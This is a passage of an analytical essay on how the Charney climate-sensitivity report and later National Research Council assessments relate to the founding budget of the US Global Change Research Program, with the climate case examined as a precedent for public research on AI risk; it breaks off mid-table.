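# Scientific Assessments and the Founding Budget of US Global Change Research, with the Case for AI Risk

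## The programme, the budget process and the argument to be tested

The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) coordinates federal agencies' research on large changes in the Earth's environment, including its climate. It first appeared in President Reagan's last budget, sent to Congress in January 1989, and Congress wrote it into law in November 1990. *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress, reports that fifteen departments and agencies take part, that Congress funds each of them directly, and that the programme is not itself an agency and has no authority over their budgets. It compiles a budget crosscut, a table that adds up the spending the agencies themselves identify as global change research. The total was about $4.2 billion for fiscal 2023, the last year with figures when the overview came out.

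The programme always dealt with more than warming. The Committee on Earth Sciences (CES), the interagency group that designed it, set out the founding strategy in *Our Changing Planet* (1989), which covered volcanoes, earthquakes, spreading deserts, acid lakes and the Antarctic ozone hole as well as greenhouse gases. The CES wanted to monitor, understand and eventually predict all of these, to give policymakers a sound scientific basis for their decisions.

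In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth, when nobody could yet show that people had warmed it. About ten years later the United States had a coordinated budget for global change research. If the estimate led to this budget, then expert judgement can persuade a government to study a latent harm, meaning one that past actions have made likely but that nobody can yet observe.

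People who want public research on AI risks have reason to care whether that is true, and some already cite the climate precedent. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN's new scientific panel on AI with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, looks for an AI equivalent of the meetings that climate scientists held in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985.

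Official histories differ on where the USGCRP began. A 1999 history from the National Academies traces its scientific roots back through Charney's panel to the nineteenth century, but names a 1982 NASA workshop as the immediate precursor. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) starts with a 1978 climate law, and the Congressional Research Service's account starts with interagency planning under Reagan. The 2010 report also credits the 1990 Act with leading to the IPCC, which was created two years before the Act. None of these histories is enough on its own to establish cause and effect.

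The programme's recent history shows that a founding law guarantees little. In April 2025, according to press reports, the Trump administration cancelled the contract that supported the programme's coordination office and dismissed those writing the next National Climate Assessment, which the 1990 Act requires. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reported that the office was back in July 2026. Its new director, Matthew Wielicki, has called climate change an "imaginary problem", according to the Eos article *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*. In August, the Rutgers climate scientist Bob Kopp urged him to withdraw a proposed amendment to the previous assessment. *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026) argued that any revision belongs in the next assessment, under the procedure that the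 Act lays down.

### How a research budget gets made

The US government has no central research fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains that each agency builds its research budget within its general request, mostly to support its own mission. Anyone who wants money for a subject that spans agencies therefore has to secure it in several agencies' budgets.

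Two White House offices shape agencies' budget requests. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the President's budget and can cut or change what an agency asks for. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was created by a 1976 law and, according to the USGCRP's *Program Structure* page, advises the President on policy and budgets where science is an important element. Each year the two offices jointly issue a memorandum on research priorities; Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) describes a recent one. Panels of the National Research Council (NRC), which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, can tell the government what the science shows and what to study next, but they have no appropriations to distribute.

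A fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 1990 began in October 1989. Work on a budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development* (2024). OMB sends agencies guidance in spring. In most agencies, the lower units draft requests, and each level above reviews and combines them into a single request, which the agency submits to OMB in early autumn. OMB examiners check the request against the President's policies. OMB then tells the agency what it has approved, a step called "passback", and the agency may appeal, in some cases to the President in person.

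The President sends the finished budget to Congress, nowadays by early February. The House and the Senate then write their own spending bills through twelve subcommittees each, reconcile the two versions and send the result to the President to sign, as the National Science Foundation's *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process* explains. If they miss the 1 October deadline, they need a stopgap law called a continuing resolution.

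The President's budget is a recommendation, and Congress can depart from it widely. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) 124% more than President Trump had requested. An appropriation is the law that lets an agency commit and spend funds. An authorising law sets up a programme or defines what an agency may do, and it may recommend a sum, but it provides no funding by itself (Saturno, 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). The Global Change Research Act of 1990 is an authorising law, and it came almost two years after the first budget request for the programme it established.

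Congress had already tried to organise climate research through the National Climate Program Act of 1978, which set up an interagency programme office. An NRC review in 1986 found the budget mechanism weak because each agency could, and often did, submit its request without regard to the others. The CES introduced the crosscut to address this. Even so, the first crosscut covered seven agencies and four separate categories of the federal budget. The committee had to ask decision-makers to treat the whole as a single effort, and Congress never voted on the total.

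The budget calendar also limits any claim that a report changed funding. Agencies start on their requests about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so a report published in 1979 could have shaped the fiscal 1982 budget from the first guidance onwards. The lead time therefore explains only two or three of the years between Charney's panel and the first global change budget. On the same schedule, agencies would have started on their fiscal 1990 requests in the spring of 1988, before that summer's North American drought made the greenhouse effect a public issue, although they and OMB could still revise the figures in the autumn.

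### Assessments, statements and plans

Three kinds of document turn up in this history, and people often call all of them "the science".

- A **scientific assessment** is a report in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows on a stated question, and how certain it is. Charney's panel wrote one, and the IPCC writes them periodically.
- A **consensus statement** is a text that many experts sign or endorse. It may contain no analysis of its own. The open letters warning that AI could threaten human existence are of this kind.
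- A **research plan** is a ranked list of questions and projects that its authors want someone to pay for.

Assessments, bare statements and research plans give a reader different things to check. A reader can follow an assessment's reasoning and look for weak steps. A bare statement gives only the names of its signatories, so the reader has to decide how much their agreement is worth. A plan can be excellent even if the harm that prompted it turns out to be small, because the research it proposes to fund includes finding out how large the harm is. The 1990 Act requires a research plan with priorities, which officials must send to Congress at least every three years. It separately requires an assessment that interprets the findings and discusses their uncertainties, at least every four years.

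A single document can both assess a problem and call for research. For example, a report by an NRC group under the oceanographer Roger Revelle assessed the carbon dioxide problem and called for a worldwide research programme. The word "consensus" adds to the confusion because United Nations University uses it for bodies like the IPCC and the UN's AI panel, whose main products are assessments.

### What "before damages were measurable" can mean

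The usual summary of the climate case is that the government paid for research before damages were measurable. "Before damages were measurable" could mean that nobody had detected a change, that is, shown that some quantity had moved outside its natural range. It could also mean that a change was plain but nobody had attributed it to a cause, or that nobody had put a price on the losses.

The ozone layer shows the difference between detection and attribution. Detection came in 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey reported steep springtime losses of ozone over Halley Bay. Scientists disagreed about the cause, with some blaming the movement of air and others solar particles. Attribution took about two more years. In August and September 1987 NASA flew research aircraft into the region from Punta Arenas in Chile and found chlorine and bromine destroying the ozone, which confirmed the part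 played by industrial chlorofluorocarbons.

Scientists took far longer to identify the human effect on climate. Charles David Keeling's measurements, which began in 1957, had shown carbon dioxide rising in the air, so scientists could measure the suspected cause decades before they could identify its effect. In January 1989 William Graham, the director of OSTP, wrote in his letter introducing *Our Changing Planet* that the relative roles of human activity and natural phenomena were still "scientifically undefined". The Committee on Earth Sciences wrote that greenhouse warming "may occur". The IPCC did not find "a discernible human influence" on the climate until 1995. A loss could be given a dollar figure without having a human cause, since the only one the committee put a sum on was the El Niño of 1982–83, a natural fluctuation in the Pacific that did billions of dollars of damage.

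So the summary holds for human-caused warming if "measurable" means attributed or costed, but not for global change as a whole. The programme also covered ozone, and scientists had found both the change in ozone and its cause more than a year before the first budget request.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that expert reports on an unseen harm produced a research budget, and could do so again, is really a chain of six.

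1. **An assessment can defensibly estimate a harm that nobody has observed.** The experts need some basis other than a record of past damage, such as well-tested physics, and an honest way of stating how far off they might be.
2. **Experts agree on the estimate.** They might agree on how much the Earth will warm and still disagree about what the warming will do or how urgently anyone should act.
3. **Someone can turn the agreement into questions that money could answer.** "The Earth will warm" is not a project. How clouds heat and cool the atmosphere, one of the gaps that the CES listed, can become one.
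4. **A budget institution turns the questions into appropriations.** In the American case that means getting several agencies, OMB and Congress to act on the same list.
5. **The reports, and not something else, moved the money.** There is no shortage of rivals. The CES itself pointed to the ozone hole and the 1988 drought as the source of public calls for action. The case study *This far and no further* describes NASA, NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) struggling for the lead in a new field, while OSTP and OMB worried that the country was getting poor value from uncoordinated work.
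6. **The research served its stated purpose.** The U.S. Code gives that purpose as helping the nation and the world to "understand, assess, predict, and respond to" global change. Better understanding alone would meet only part of it.

The first four describe a route by which a report could lead to a budget. All four could be true of climate and the fifth still false, if the money came for other reasons and officials used the reports to justify it. A middle possibility is that the reports did not prompt the spending but gave officials a ready list of things to fund once a drought or an ozone hole had made them willing to spend. Someone hoping to repeat the result for AI would need to know which happened, because in the middle case a good report might sit unused for years until some event made it useful.

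### Dates, 1977 to 1990

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | The NRC publishes *Energy and Climate*, from a panel under Roger Revelle |
| 1978 | Congress passes the National Climate Program Act |
| 1979 | The first World Climate Conference meets; Charney's panel reports |
| 1982 | Richard Goody leads a NASA workshop on "global habitability" |
| 1983 | The NRC publishes *Changing Climate* |
| 1985 | The British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone losses; climate scientists meet at Villach |
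| 1986 | The NRC and a NASA committee each publish proposals for global change research |
| 1987 | NASA, NOAA and NSF write jointly to OMB to propose a coordinated budget presentation |
| 6 March 1987 | William Graham signs the charter of the CES |
| 1988 | Two UN bodies set up the IPCC; drought strikes North America |
| January 1989 | The CES publishes *Our Changing Planet* with the budget for fiscal 1990 |
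| July 1989 | The CES publishes its first full research plan |
| Early 1990 | The request for fiscal 1991 passes a billion dollars |
| 16 November 1990 | The Global Change Research Act becomes law |

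## The Charney report: estimating a warming that could not yet be seen

In the climate case, Premise 1, that experts can defensibly estimate an unobserved harm, rests mainly on one short report by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after carbon dioxide in the air doubles, at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The group spent five days in July 1979 judging other people's calculations and consulted one another for some weeks afterwards, without taking measurements or building a model of their own.

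### How the study came about

In July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion plan to reduce oil imports by making liquid fuel from coal and shale. Burning such fuel would release more carbon dioxide than the existing mix of fossil fuels, an objection raised in the *Washington Post* by Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist who had led a carbon dioxide study for the defence advisory group JASON. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) traces the Charney study to his article. The article drew the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had recently warned about the same problem. Ribicoff asked Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, for scientific guidance. Because the matter seemed urgent, the chairman of the NRC contacted Charney directly.

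Charney's own preface gives a different origin, in which the director of the OSTP, Carter's science adviser Frank Press, asked the Academy for the study. The climate modeller James Hansen also begins with Press's request in his draft memoir, *Charney's Puzzle* (2024). According to the Pulitzer Center's *Losing Earth Full Text Summary*, the OSTP wanted to know whether things were as dire as MacDonald predicted. *A Personal Perspective on the Public Policy Implications of the Charney Report* (2009), a conference talk by someone who worked with MacDonald, also says that his briefings of policymakers helped bring about the study.

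The accounts are compatible if Ribicoff and Press both approached Handler. MacDonald appears in nearly all of them. The government did request the assessment, but MacDonald, a scientist worried about warming, had done much to prompt the request, and an energy bill gave him an occasion to raise his concern.

The nine members met at the Academy's summer centre in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. They were mostly meteorologists and oceanographers, and included Richard Goody of Harvard, who would lead NASA's "global habitability" workshop three years later. The NRC's Climate Research Board oversaw the study. Its chairman, Verner Suomi, wrote in the foreword that he had gone outside the board's membership in the hope of finding unbiased views. The National Academy of Sciences' 1979 edition of *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* lists only one person, Cecil Leith of the National Center for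 Atmospheric Research, as a member of both the board and the study group.

### One conditional question

The OSTP had asked the panel to identify the premises behind current understanding of the carbon dioxide problem, quantify their uncertainty, and summarize the whole issue for policymakers. A full answer would have required forecasts of how much fuel people would burn, how many trees they would cut, where the carbon would go and how societies would cope. The panel wrote that it was not competent to predict the workings of human society, and it left the response of forests and soils to an international committee that had just reviewed the subject.

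The remaining question was how well anyone could project the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule.

According to Nierenberg and colleagues, one reason for narrowing the task was lack of time. The panel's short chapter on carbon suggests a better reason. The date when carbon dioxide would double could vary by a century or more depending on economic choices that no physicist could foresee, while the warming that a doubling would eventually cause did not depend on those choices. If fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, carbon dioxide would double by about 2030. At 2% growth it would double 15 to 20 years later, and with constant fuel use it would not double until well into the twenty-second century.

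Charney simplified further by asking only for the warming at equilibrium, once the Earth again gives off as much energy as it takes in, and by holding the ice sheets fixed. Hansen thinks the report lasted because of these choices. Carter and Press were probably more interested in the next few decades, but warming over that period depends on how fast the ocean takes up heat, which the panel did not understand well enough.

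The resulting number was also easy for modellers and officials to share. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes climate sensitivity as a particularly stable example of a "boundary object", something that lets knowledge from complex models enter policy in a simple form. But a figure for climate sensitivity does not show when the warming will happen or where it will do damage.

### From four watts to three degrees

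Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise carry heat away to space. The panel estimated that doubling its concentration would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre, averaged over the globe, if nothing else in the atmosphere changed. It considered that figure accurate to within 25%. Several methods of calculation gave the same value, and researchers had tested the methods directly against laboratory measurements and indirectly against satellite data. Crude calculations could be far off, and the panel noted that an interim version of the JASON report had arrived at 6 to 8 watts.

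To turn heating into warming, the panel used a simple formula:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔQ is the extra heating. The feedback parameter λ is how many extra watts per square metre the Earth loses for each degree it warms. If the Earth simply radiated like a black body, λ would be about 4 and the warming would be 4 ÷ 4, or 1°C.

Feedbacks change λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a strong greenhouse gas. The panel thought it plausible that relative humidity would stay the same as the air warmed, and models roughly supported this. In that case, the extra vapour halves λ and doubles the warming. Warming also shrinks snow and ice cover, exposing darker ground and sea that absorb more sunlight. The panel thought this lowered λ by between 0.1 and 0.9, most likely by 0.3.

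| What the calculation includes | λ (watts per square metre per °C) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct heating only | about 4 | 1°C |
| Water vapour as well | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 2°C |
| Snow and ice as well | 1.7 ± 0.8 | 2.4°C (1.6 to 4.5°C) |

The last range is lopsided because λ is in the denominator. Raising λ by 0.8 takes 0.8°C off the warming, while lowering it by the same amount adds about 2°C. That makes the upper end of climate sensitivity harder to pin down than the lower end. The range also treats the 4 watts as exact. If the heating were off by 25% as well, and both errors pushed the same way, the warming could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.6°C.

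Clouds were the weak point in the estimate. They cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. The panel calculated that 1% more cloud at every level would cut absorbed sunlight by 0.9 watts per square metre and escaping heat by 0.5, for a net cooling of 0.4. Low and probably middle clouds cool the surface, while high cirrus seemed to warm it, so the effect on warming depended on which clouds would change. Nobody had cloud observations detailed enough to check the models on this. The panel also warned that a model tuned to reproduce the clouds of today's climate could still be wrong about how clouds would respond to more carbon dioxide.

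### How the panel set its range

The panel based its final estimate mainly on general circulation models, which calculate how air, heat and moisture move around a three-dimensional globe. It had five sets of results, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at a NOAA laboratory and two from Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. Only one of the five had been published.

| Run | Geography | Seasons | Clouds respond | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | How the panel had it |
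|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Simplified | No | No | about 3°C (one hemisphere) | Published in 1975 |
| Manabe 2 | Simplified | No | Yes | about 3°C (one hemisphere) | Manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | Realistic | Yes | No | about 2°C | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | Realistic | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | Realistic | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

The panel set aside a British model because its operators had fixed sea surface temperatures in advance, and surface warming was what the panel wanted to estimate.

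The panel then examined why the two groups disagreed. In Hansen's model, rising air carried moisture and cloud too high, which exaggerated the warming; in Manabe's, it probably did not carry them high enough. When Hansen's group used Manabe's method of handling rising air in a version of its own model, much less moisture and cloud reached the upper levels. Snow and ice also extended too far towards the equator in Hansen's model and not far enough in two of Manabe's. The panel therefore took Manabe's results as a lower bound, 2°C, and Hansen's as an upper bound, 3.5°C. The upper figure came from the run with seasons, which the panel considered the more realistic of Hansen's two. It called these bounds "at best informed guesses".

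Finally, the Charney report used judgment to widen the range. It lowered the bottom by only 0.5°C, because it had found no evidence of any strong effect that would reduce the warming. It raised the top by 1°C, because the effect of high clouds was so uncertain. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

*Climate sensitivity* (Gavin, 2006), a post on the blog RealClimate, gives a popular, simpler version of the story, in which Charney averaged 2°C from Manabe and 4°C from Hansen and added half a degree on either side. This version produces the same numbers but leaves out the panel's reasons for trusting some results more than others. The panel explained the extra degree for high clouds, for example, so a reader of the report can dispute it.

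Hansen took three more years to analyse his own model, and his results support the panel's worry about clouds. Water vapour and ice together raised the warming from 1.2 to 2.4°C in his model, and from 1.2 to 2.0°C in Manabe's, where clouds could not change. Clouds caused most of the remaining difference between Manabe's 2°C and Hansen's 4°C.

### What "probable error" meant, and how the range has fared

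The panel called its margin of 1.5°C a "probable error" without defining the term. According to Hansen, Charney later explained that there was at least a 50% chance that the true value lay between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

The numbers have changed little since. A second Academy panel reaffirmed them in 1982, Physics Today reported. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, according to the Inter Press Service. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), the work of 25 scientists, concluded that the evidence justified a narrower range. It combined several kinds of evidence, including the record of measured temperatures, from which Charney's panel could have learned very little. The IPCC's "very likely" range in 2021 was 2 to 5°C, according to the American Institute of Physics's online history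 of climate models.

Forty years of research did add confidence, even though both ranges are three degrees wide. "Very likely" in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 90%, against 50% for Charney's range. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, in Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity*, thinks that the 1979 range was far too narrow for what the panel knew, and that better estimates of the uncertainty have since hidden much of the progress. If he is right, the panel was somewhat lucky that its central figure has held up so well. Premise 1 requires the estimate to have been reasonable on the evidence of 1979, and the later confirmation doesn't show that it was.

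### Looking for something that would cancel the warming

The panel also claimed that the warming would not be negligible, which matters more to the premise than the exact range. To support it, members looked for effects that might counteract the warming.

More low and middle cloud was the obvious effect that might counter the warming. By the panel's figures, total cloud cover would have to grow by about 10% to offset all 4 watts. In the model results, clouds had little or no effect, or added to the warming. The panel also considered whether a warmer world might have weaker winds, and therefore ocean currents that carried less heat towards the poles. It concluded that this would mostly change where the warming happened, with little effect on the total. The panel wrote that it had tried but "been unable to find" any effect that would make the warming negligible or reverse it.

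The failure to find an overlooked effect was limited evidence, because the panel had only five days at Woods Hole and admitted that it could never be sure it had not missed something. The models' agreement also proved little about ocean heat or clouds, since none of them included the heat carried by ocean currents and all of them treated clouds crudely.

But the two model groups had worked independently, and the much simpler calculation with λ gave nearly the same range. The warming could be negligible only if some unknown effect cancelled both the direct heating and the water vapour feedback, the parts of the calculation that physicists understood best. In a 2011 retrospective cited by the American Institute of Physics, a group of experts credited the report's success to this emphasis on theory and simple models. This emphasis also explains why the panel could be more confident about the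 existence of the warming than about its size.

### How much warming the estimate implied for 1979

The panel's figures also show why nobody could see the effect yet. Carbon dioxide had probably stood at about 290 parts per million in the middle of the nineteenth century, and by 1979 it had reached 334. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of heat, whatever the starting level. The panel relied on this rule itself when it halved one of Manabe's results for quadrupled carbon dioxide to get a figure for a doubling. The eventual warming from the rise up to 1979 is therefore:

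3°C × log₂(334 ÷ 290) = 3°C × 0.204 ≈ 0.6°C

A sensitivity of 1.5°C gives an equilibrium warming of 0.3°C from carbon dioxide alone, and a sensitivity of 4.5°C gives 0.9°C. The actual warming by 1979 would have been smaller because the ocean was still absorbing heat.

Natural variation could easily hide a change of that size. The global temperature rose from the late nineteenth century, fell for a while in the middle of the twentieth and then began to rise again, even though carbon dioxide increased throughout. In the early 1980s Hansen's group matched this curve fairly well, but only by including volcanic dust and changes in the sun as well as carbon dioxide. The American Institute of Physics describes the solar part of the calculation as close to guesswork. The mid-century dip also encouraged talk of a coming ice age, though Peterson (2008) found that greenhouse warming already dominated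 the scientific literature of 1965 to 1979.

Even if natural variations had been fully explained, the temperature record alone could not have shown how sensitive the climate was, so the Charney panel had to rely on physics. In 1995 the IPCC put the total warming since the late nineteenth century at 0.3 to 0.6°C. That could mean that sensitivity was low and nearly all the warming had already occurred, or that it was high and half the warming was still to come.

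### Why waiting for a warning might not work

Scientists had usually assumed that only about the top 70 metres of the ocean affected the timing of the warming. This layer mixes quickly, and the air would come into balance with it within about a decade. The panel thought this seriously underestimated how much heat the ocean could absorb. In the subtropical gyres, which cover more than half of the ocean's surface, winds push surface water together and pump it downwards by 10 to 20 centimetres a day. Radioactive traces from nuclear weapons tests had turned up in the waters below, showing that material from the surface was reaching them. With those waters included, the ocean could absorb nearly ten times as much heat over a few decades as the top layer alone, which could delay the full warming by several decades.

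The harm from carbon dioxide is partly latent, because the gas builds up in the air, takes centuries to decline, and causes warming that arrives decades late. A government that relies on measured temperatures therefore sees only part of the warming that past emissions will bring. By the time the signal is clear, a large change may already be inevitable. Suomi wrote in his foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

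If the ocean can delay the warming for decades, a flat temperature record is only weak evidence against the estimate, and a sceptic could fairly object that the panel was making excuses for missing evidence. The panel answered that independent evidence from winds, chemical tracers and measurements of heat in the ocean supported the delay. Without such evidence, it would be hard to tell a real but hidden harm from one that does not exist.

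Later work has changed the details. Hansen writes that the delay depends strongly on climate sensitivity and runs to centuries, so the panel's "several decades" was too short. The American Institute of Physics says temperatures would level off soon after people stopped carbon dioxide from rising. This holds if emissions stop altogether, because the ocean then draws some of the gas out of the air. If the concentration stayed at double its old level, as in the panel's question, the delayed warming would still arrive. The institute still considers the 1979 warning valid, because economies and governments change slowly and would emit much more between noticing the problem and ending it.

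### What the report left out

The panel did not forecast emissions, and it did not trust the models on regional climate. Two models could agree on averages for bands of latitude and still produce very different monsoons and rainfall. The panel wrote that regional changes might well be significant for society but that nobody could yet project them adequately.

This limits how far the report supports premise 1. Farmers and cities suffer from droughts, floods and heat in particular places, and the panel had no usable forecast for any place. It estimated a physical change but not the harm that would follow. This gap mattered in 1979 because scientists still disagreed about how bad a warmer world would be. The premise therefore holds for the warming, but only by inference for the damage.

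The panel also did not recommend a policy or list research to fund. Nierenberg and colleagues stress this in response to later writers who have read the report as a call to action. Suomi's line about waiting comes closest to one, but it proposes nothing. Hansen regrets the restraint. The OSTP had asked for a summary for policymakers and the administration was promoting coal, and he wonders whether the scientists should have explained what different energy policies would mean for the climate. Perhaps they should have, but they would have needed forecasts of fuel use, which they had just said they were not qualified to make, and the energy advice would have given its critics an easy way to attack the physics.

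### Reception

The OSTP wrote on 5 October 1979 that it had not yet had a chance to examine the Charney report, but it was already asking for a follow-up. In particular, it wanted to know how far off the problem was, a question the panel had deliberately avoided.

The Climate Research Board discussed the report on 18 October and was unhappy. Handler had sent it out with disclaimers, but people had taken it as the board's formal position. The board objected to the "hurried and irregular procedures employed in its organization", according to minutes quoted by Nierenberg and colleagues. Members appreciated how much the panel had done in so little time, but wanted future studies to be more orderly and to involve the board more fully. Some of the irritation may have arisen because Suomi had deliberately gone outside the board. The complaint concerned procedure, and the National Academy of Sciences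 stated in the front matter that a separate group had reviewed the report before publication. Many climate scientists also had scientific doubts, because they considered the models incomplete.

The press was more impressed. *Science* summarised the report on 23 November under the headline "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", as All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* records.

A little money also followed. NASA immediately gave Hansen's group $100,000 for carbon dioxide research and approved $230,000 a year from the next fiscal year, plus another $100,000 a year to start work on clouds. Hansen suspects that Charney's good opinion of his work may have helped. The sums were tiny compared with the billion-dollar request of 1990, and they went to one laboratory whose model the panel had used.

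Frank Press, whose office had requested the study, remained unconvinced that the public needed to worry. In April 1980 he objected angrily to a draft report on carbon dioxide from another White House body, the Council on Environmental Quality. He thought it a disservice to alarm people about hazards that were "so speculative and uncertain" while the country was struggling with energy, inflation and foreign affairs. Charney's panel had given him good reason to expect warming, but it had also told him that nobody could yet adequately project the hazards.

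## What the National Research Council's experts agreed on, 1977 to 1983

Frank Press sent his complaint to Gus Speth, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, on 14 April 1980. It concerned the hazards of warming and was compatible with every figure in the Charney report. Nierenberg and colleagues note that the council then revised its draft and did not publish it until January 1981. The White House had feared that worries about carbon dioxide might stall the energy bill, but Congress had passed the bill long before the council published.

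Premise 2, that experts agree on the estimate, therefore concerns only the size of the warming. "Consensus" can also mean agreement on how serious the warming would be, or on what to do about it. The NRC's reports of 1977 to 1983, and one by a group of defence advisers, show strong agreement on the size of the warming, much less on its seriousness, and almost none in favour of acting soon.

### The size of the warming

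*Energy and Climate* (1977) addressed a wider question than Charney's, whether the heat, particles or gases from energy use could change the global climate. Roger Revelle's panel at first suspected that large clusters of power stations might disturb rainfall. The report's opening chapter, the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, explains why the panel settled on carbon dioxide. Waste heat would remain tiny compared with sunlight, and particles stay in the lower atmosphere for only weeks. If people kept burning mainly coal, carbon dioxide could peak between 2150 and 2200 at four to eight times its preindustrial level. Manabe's model gave 2 to 3°C of warming for each doubling, and an eightfold rise is three doublings, so the panel warned of possible warming of more than 6°C.

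The defence advisers belonged to JASON, for which Gordon MacDonald had led a carbon dioxide study. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) examined where the gas came from, where it went and how much it would warm each latitude. They were mostly physicists and built their own simple models. Two rough treatments of the atmosphere gave warming of 2.8°C and nearly 4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. A fuller model gave 2.4°C on average, with 0.7°C at the equator and 10 to 12°C at the poles. They admitted that this model handled clouds badly, and many climate specialists thought it too simple. But the JASON group had started almost from scratch, and its estimates still fell within the range that Charney's panel published a few months later.

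In 1982 the CO2/Climate Review Panel, led by the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky, reviewed Charney's estimate in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Second Assessment*. The panel found no reason to revise it substantially, although two recent studies had predicted far less warming. It thought such studies were wrong because they considered only the heat balance at the ground, or measured how one place responded to a brief change in radiation. Extra carbon dioxide heats both the ground and the lower atmosphere, which exchange heat, so a calculation for the ground alone can miss most of the warming. The panel let the dissenters read its report, but Smagorinsky wrote in the preface that they "remain unconvinced".

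These reports were only partly independent of one another. The 1982 panel included Manabe and Hansen, whose results Charney's group had judged from outside. Smagorinsky directed the laboratory where Manabe worked. William Nierenberg, the oceanographic institute director who chaired the next NRC study, had co-written the JASON report. Much of the agreement therefore came from the same few models and people. JASON's calculation was the closest to an independent check.

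Nierenberg's committee published the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* in October 1983. It kept Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity but considered the lower part more probable. That judgment came from a group under Gunter Weller, which had compared the temperature record with the rise in carbon dioxide. The result depended on the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. If that level had been 300 parts per million, the increase up to 1979 was only 0.15 of a doubling. If it had been 265, the lowest estimate the committee considered, the increase was 0.33 of a doubling, and the same observed warming would imply a sensitivity less than half as large. Weller's group concluded that the sensitivity could be as high as 4.5°C in the first case but had to be below about 3°C if the preindustrial level was well under 300.

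Hansen (1984) inferred a higher sensitivity than the committee had. It estimated that the ocean delays warming by roughly a century if feedbacks multiply the direct warming three or four times, which would make the temperature record a poor guide to sensitivity. The scientific disagreement was largely about which half of Charney's range to favour.

### How serious it would be

The 1977 panel thought that society could probably adjust to a changed climate, given enough time and international cooperation. Over shorter periods, the National Academies warned, the effects might be "adverse, perhaps even catastrophic". The panel thought farmers might have to move the American Corn Belt north, onto acid soils that would need expensive treatment. The worst effects might come at the edges of the dry regions, but nobody could predict which way those edges would move.

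In JASON's abstract, MacDonald and colleagues wrote that warming "will not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere", which reads as a caution to people who expected an improvement. In 1982 Smagorinsky's panel wrote that the consensus on the "nature and magnitude of the problem" had stayed remarkably constant. But on human welfare it said only that nobody denied some influence, a statement even an optimist could have accepted.

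By then the Academy had asked social scientists for help. In spring 1980 the economist Thomas Schelling led a small group that included Revelle, Smagorinsky, William Nierenberg and the ecologist George Woodwell. In its letter, the group predicted "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions" for every country. It also wrote that it believed "we can learn faster than the problem can develop", according to Nierenberg and colleagues.

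Most chapters of *Changing Climate* put the trouble further in the future. Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres over the next century, against 144 to 217 in earlier studies. A workshop he chaired had concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was highly unlikely to disappear within 200 years. The agricultural scientist Paul Waggoner foresaw little harm to American farming, apart from a possible shortage of irrigation water. Yet the executive summary called the committee "deeply concerned" and added, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." In the preface, the chairman wrote of "concern, but not panic".

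The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe, who wrote the chapter on emissions, also expected slower change. Earlier forecasters had often just extended the growth of fossil fuel use at about 4.3% a year, which doubles carbon dioxide by about 2035. Nordhaus proposed giving low, medium and high values to population growth, economic growth, the ease of replacing carbon fuels and other variables, then running the combinations to estimate how likely each outcome was. In the average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million around 2070. He and Yohe defended this method in the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate*, writing that considering a possible path without its likelihood was "a formula for frustration", since people would argue endlessly about which path to take seriously.

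Such an argument began immediately. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Steven Seidel and Dale Keyes, two days before *Changing Climate* appeared. Nierenberg and colleagues give the main forecasts of both reports.

| | *Changing Climate* | EPA report |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | about 2070 in the average case | by 2060 |
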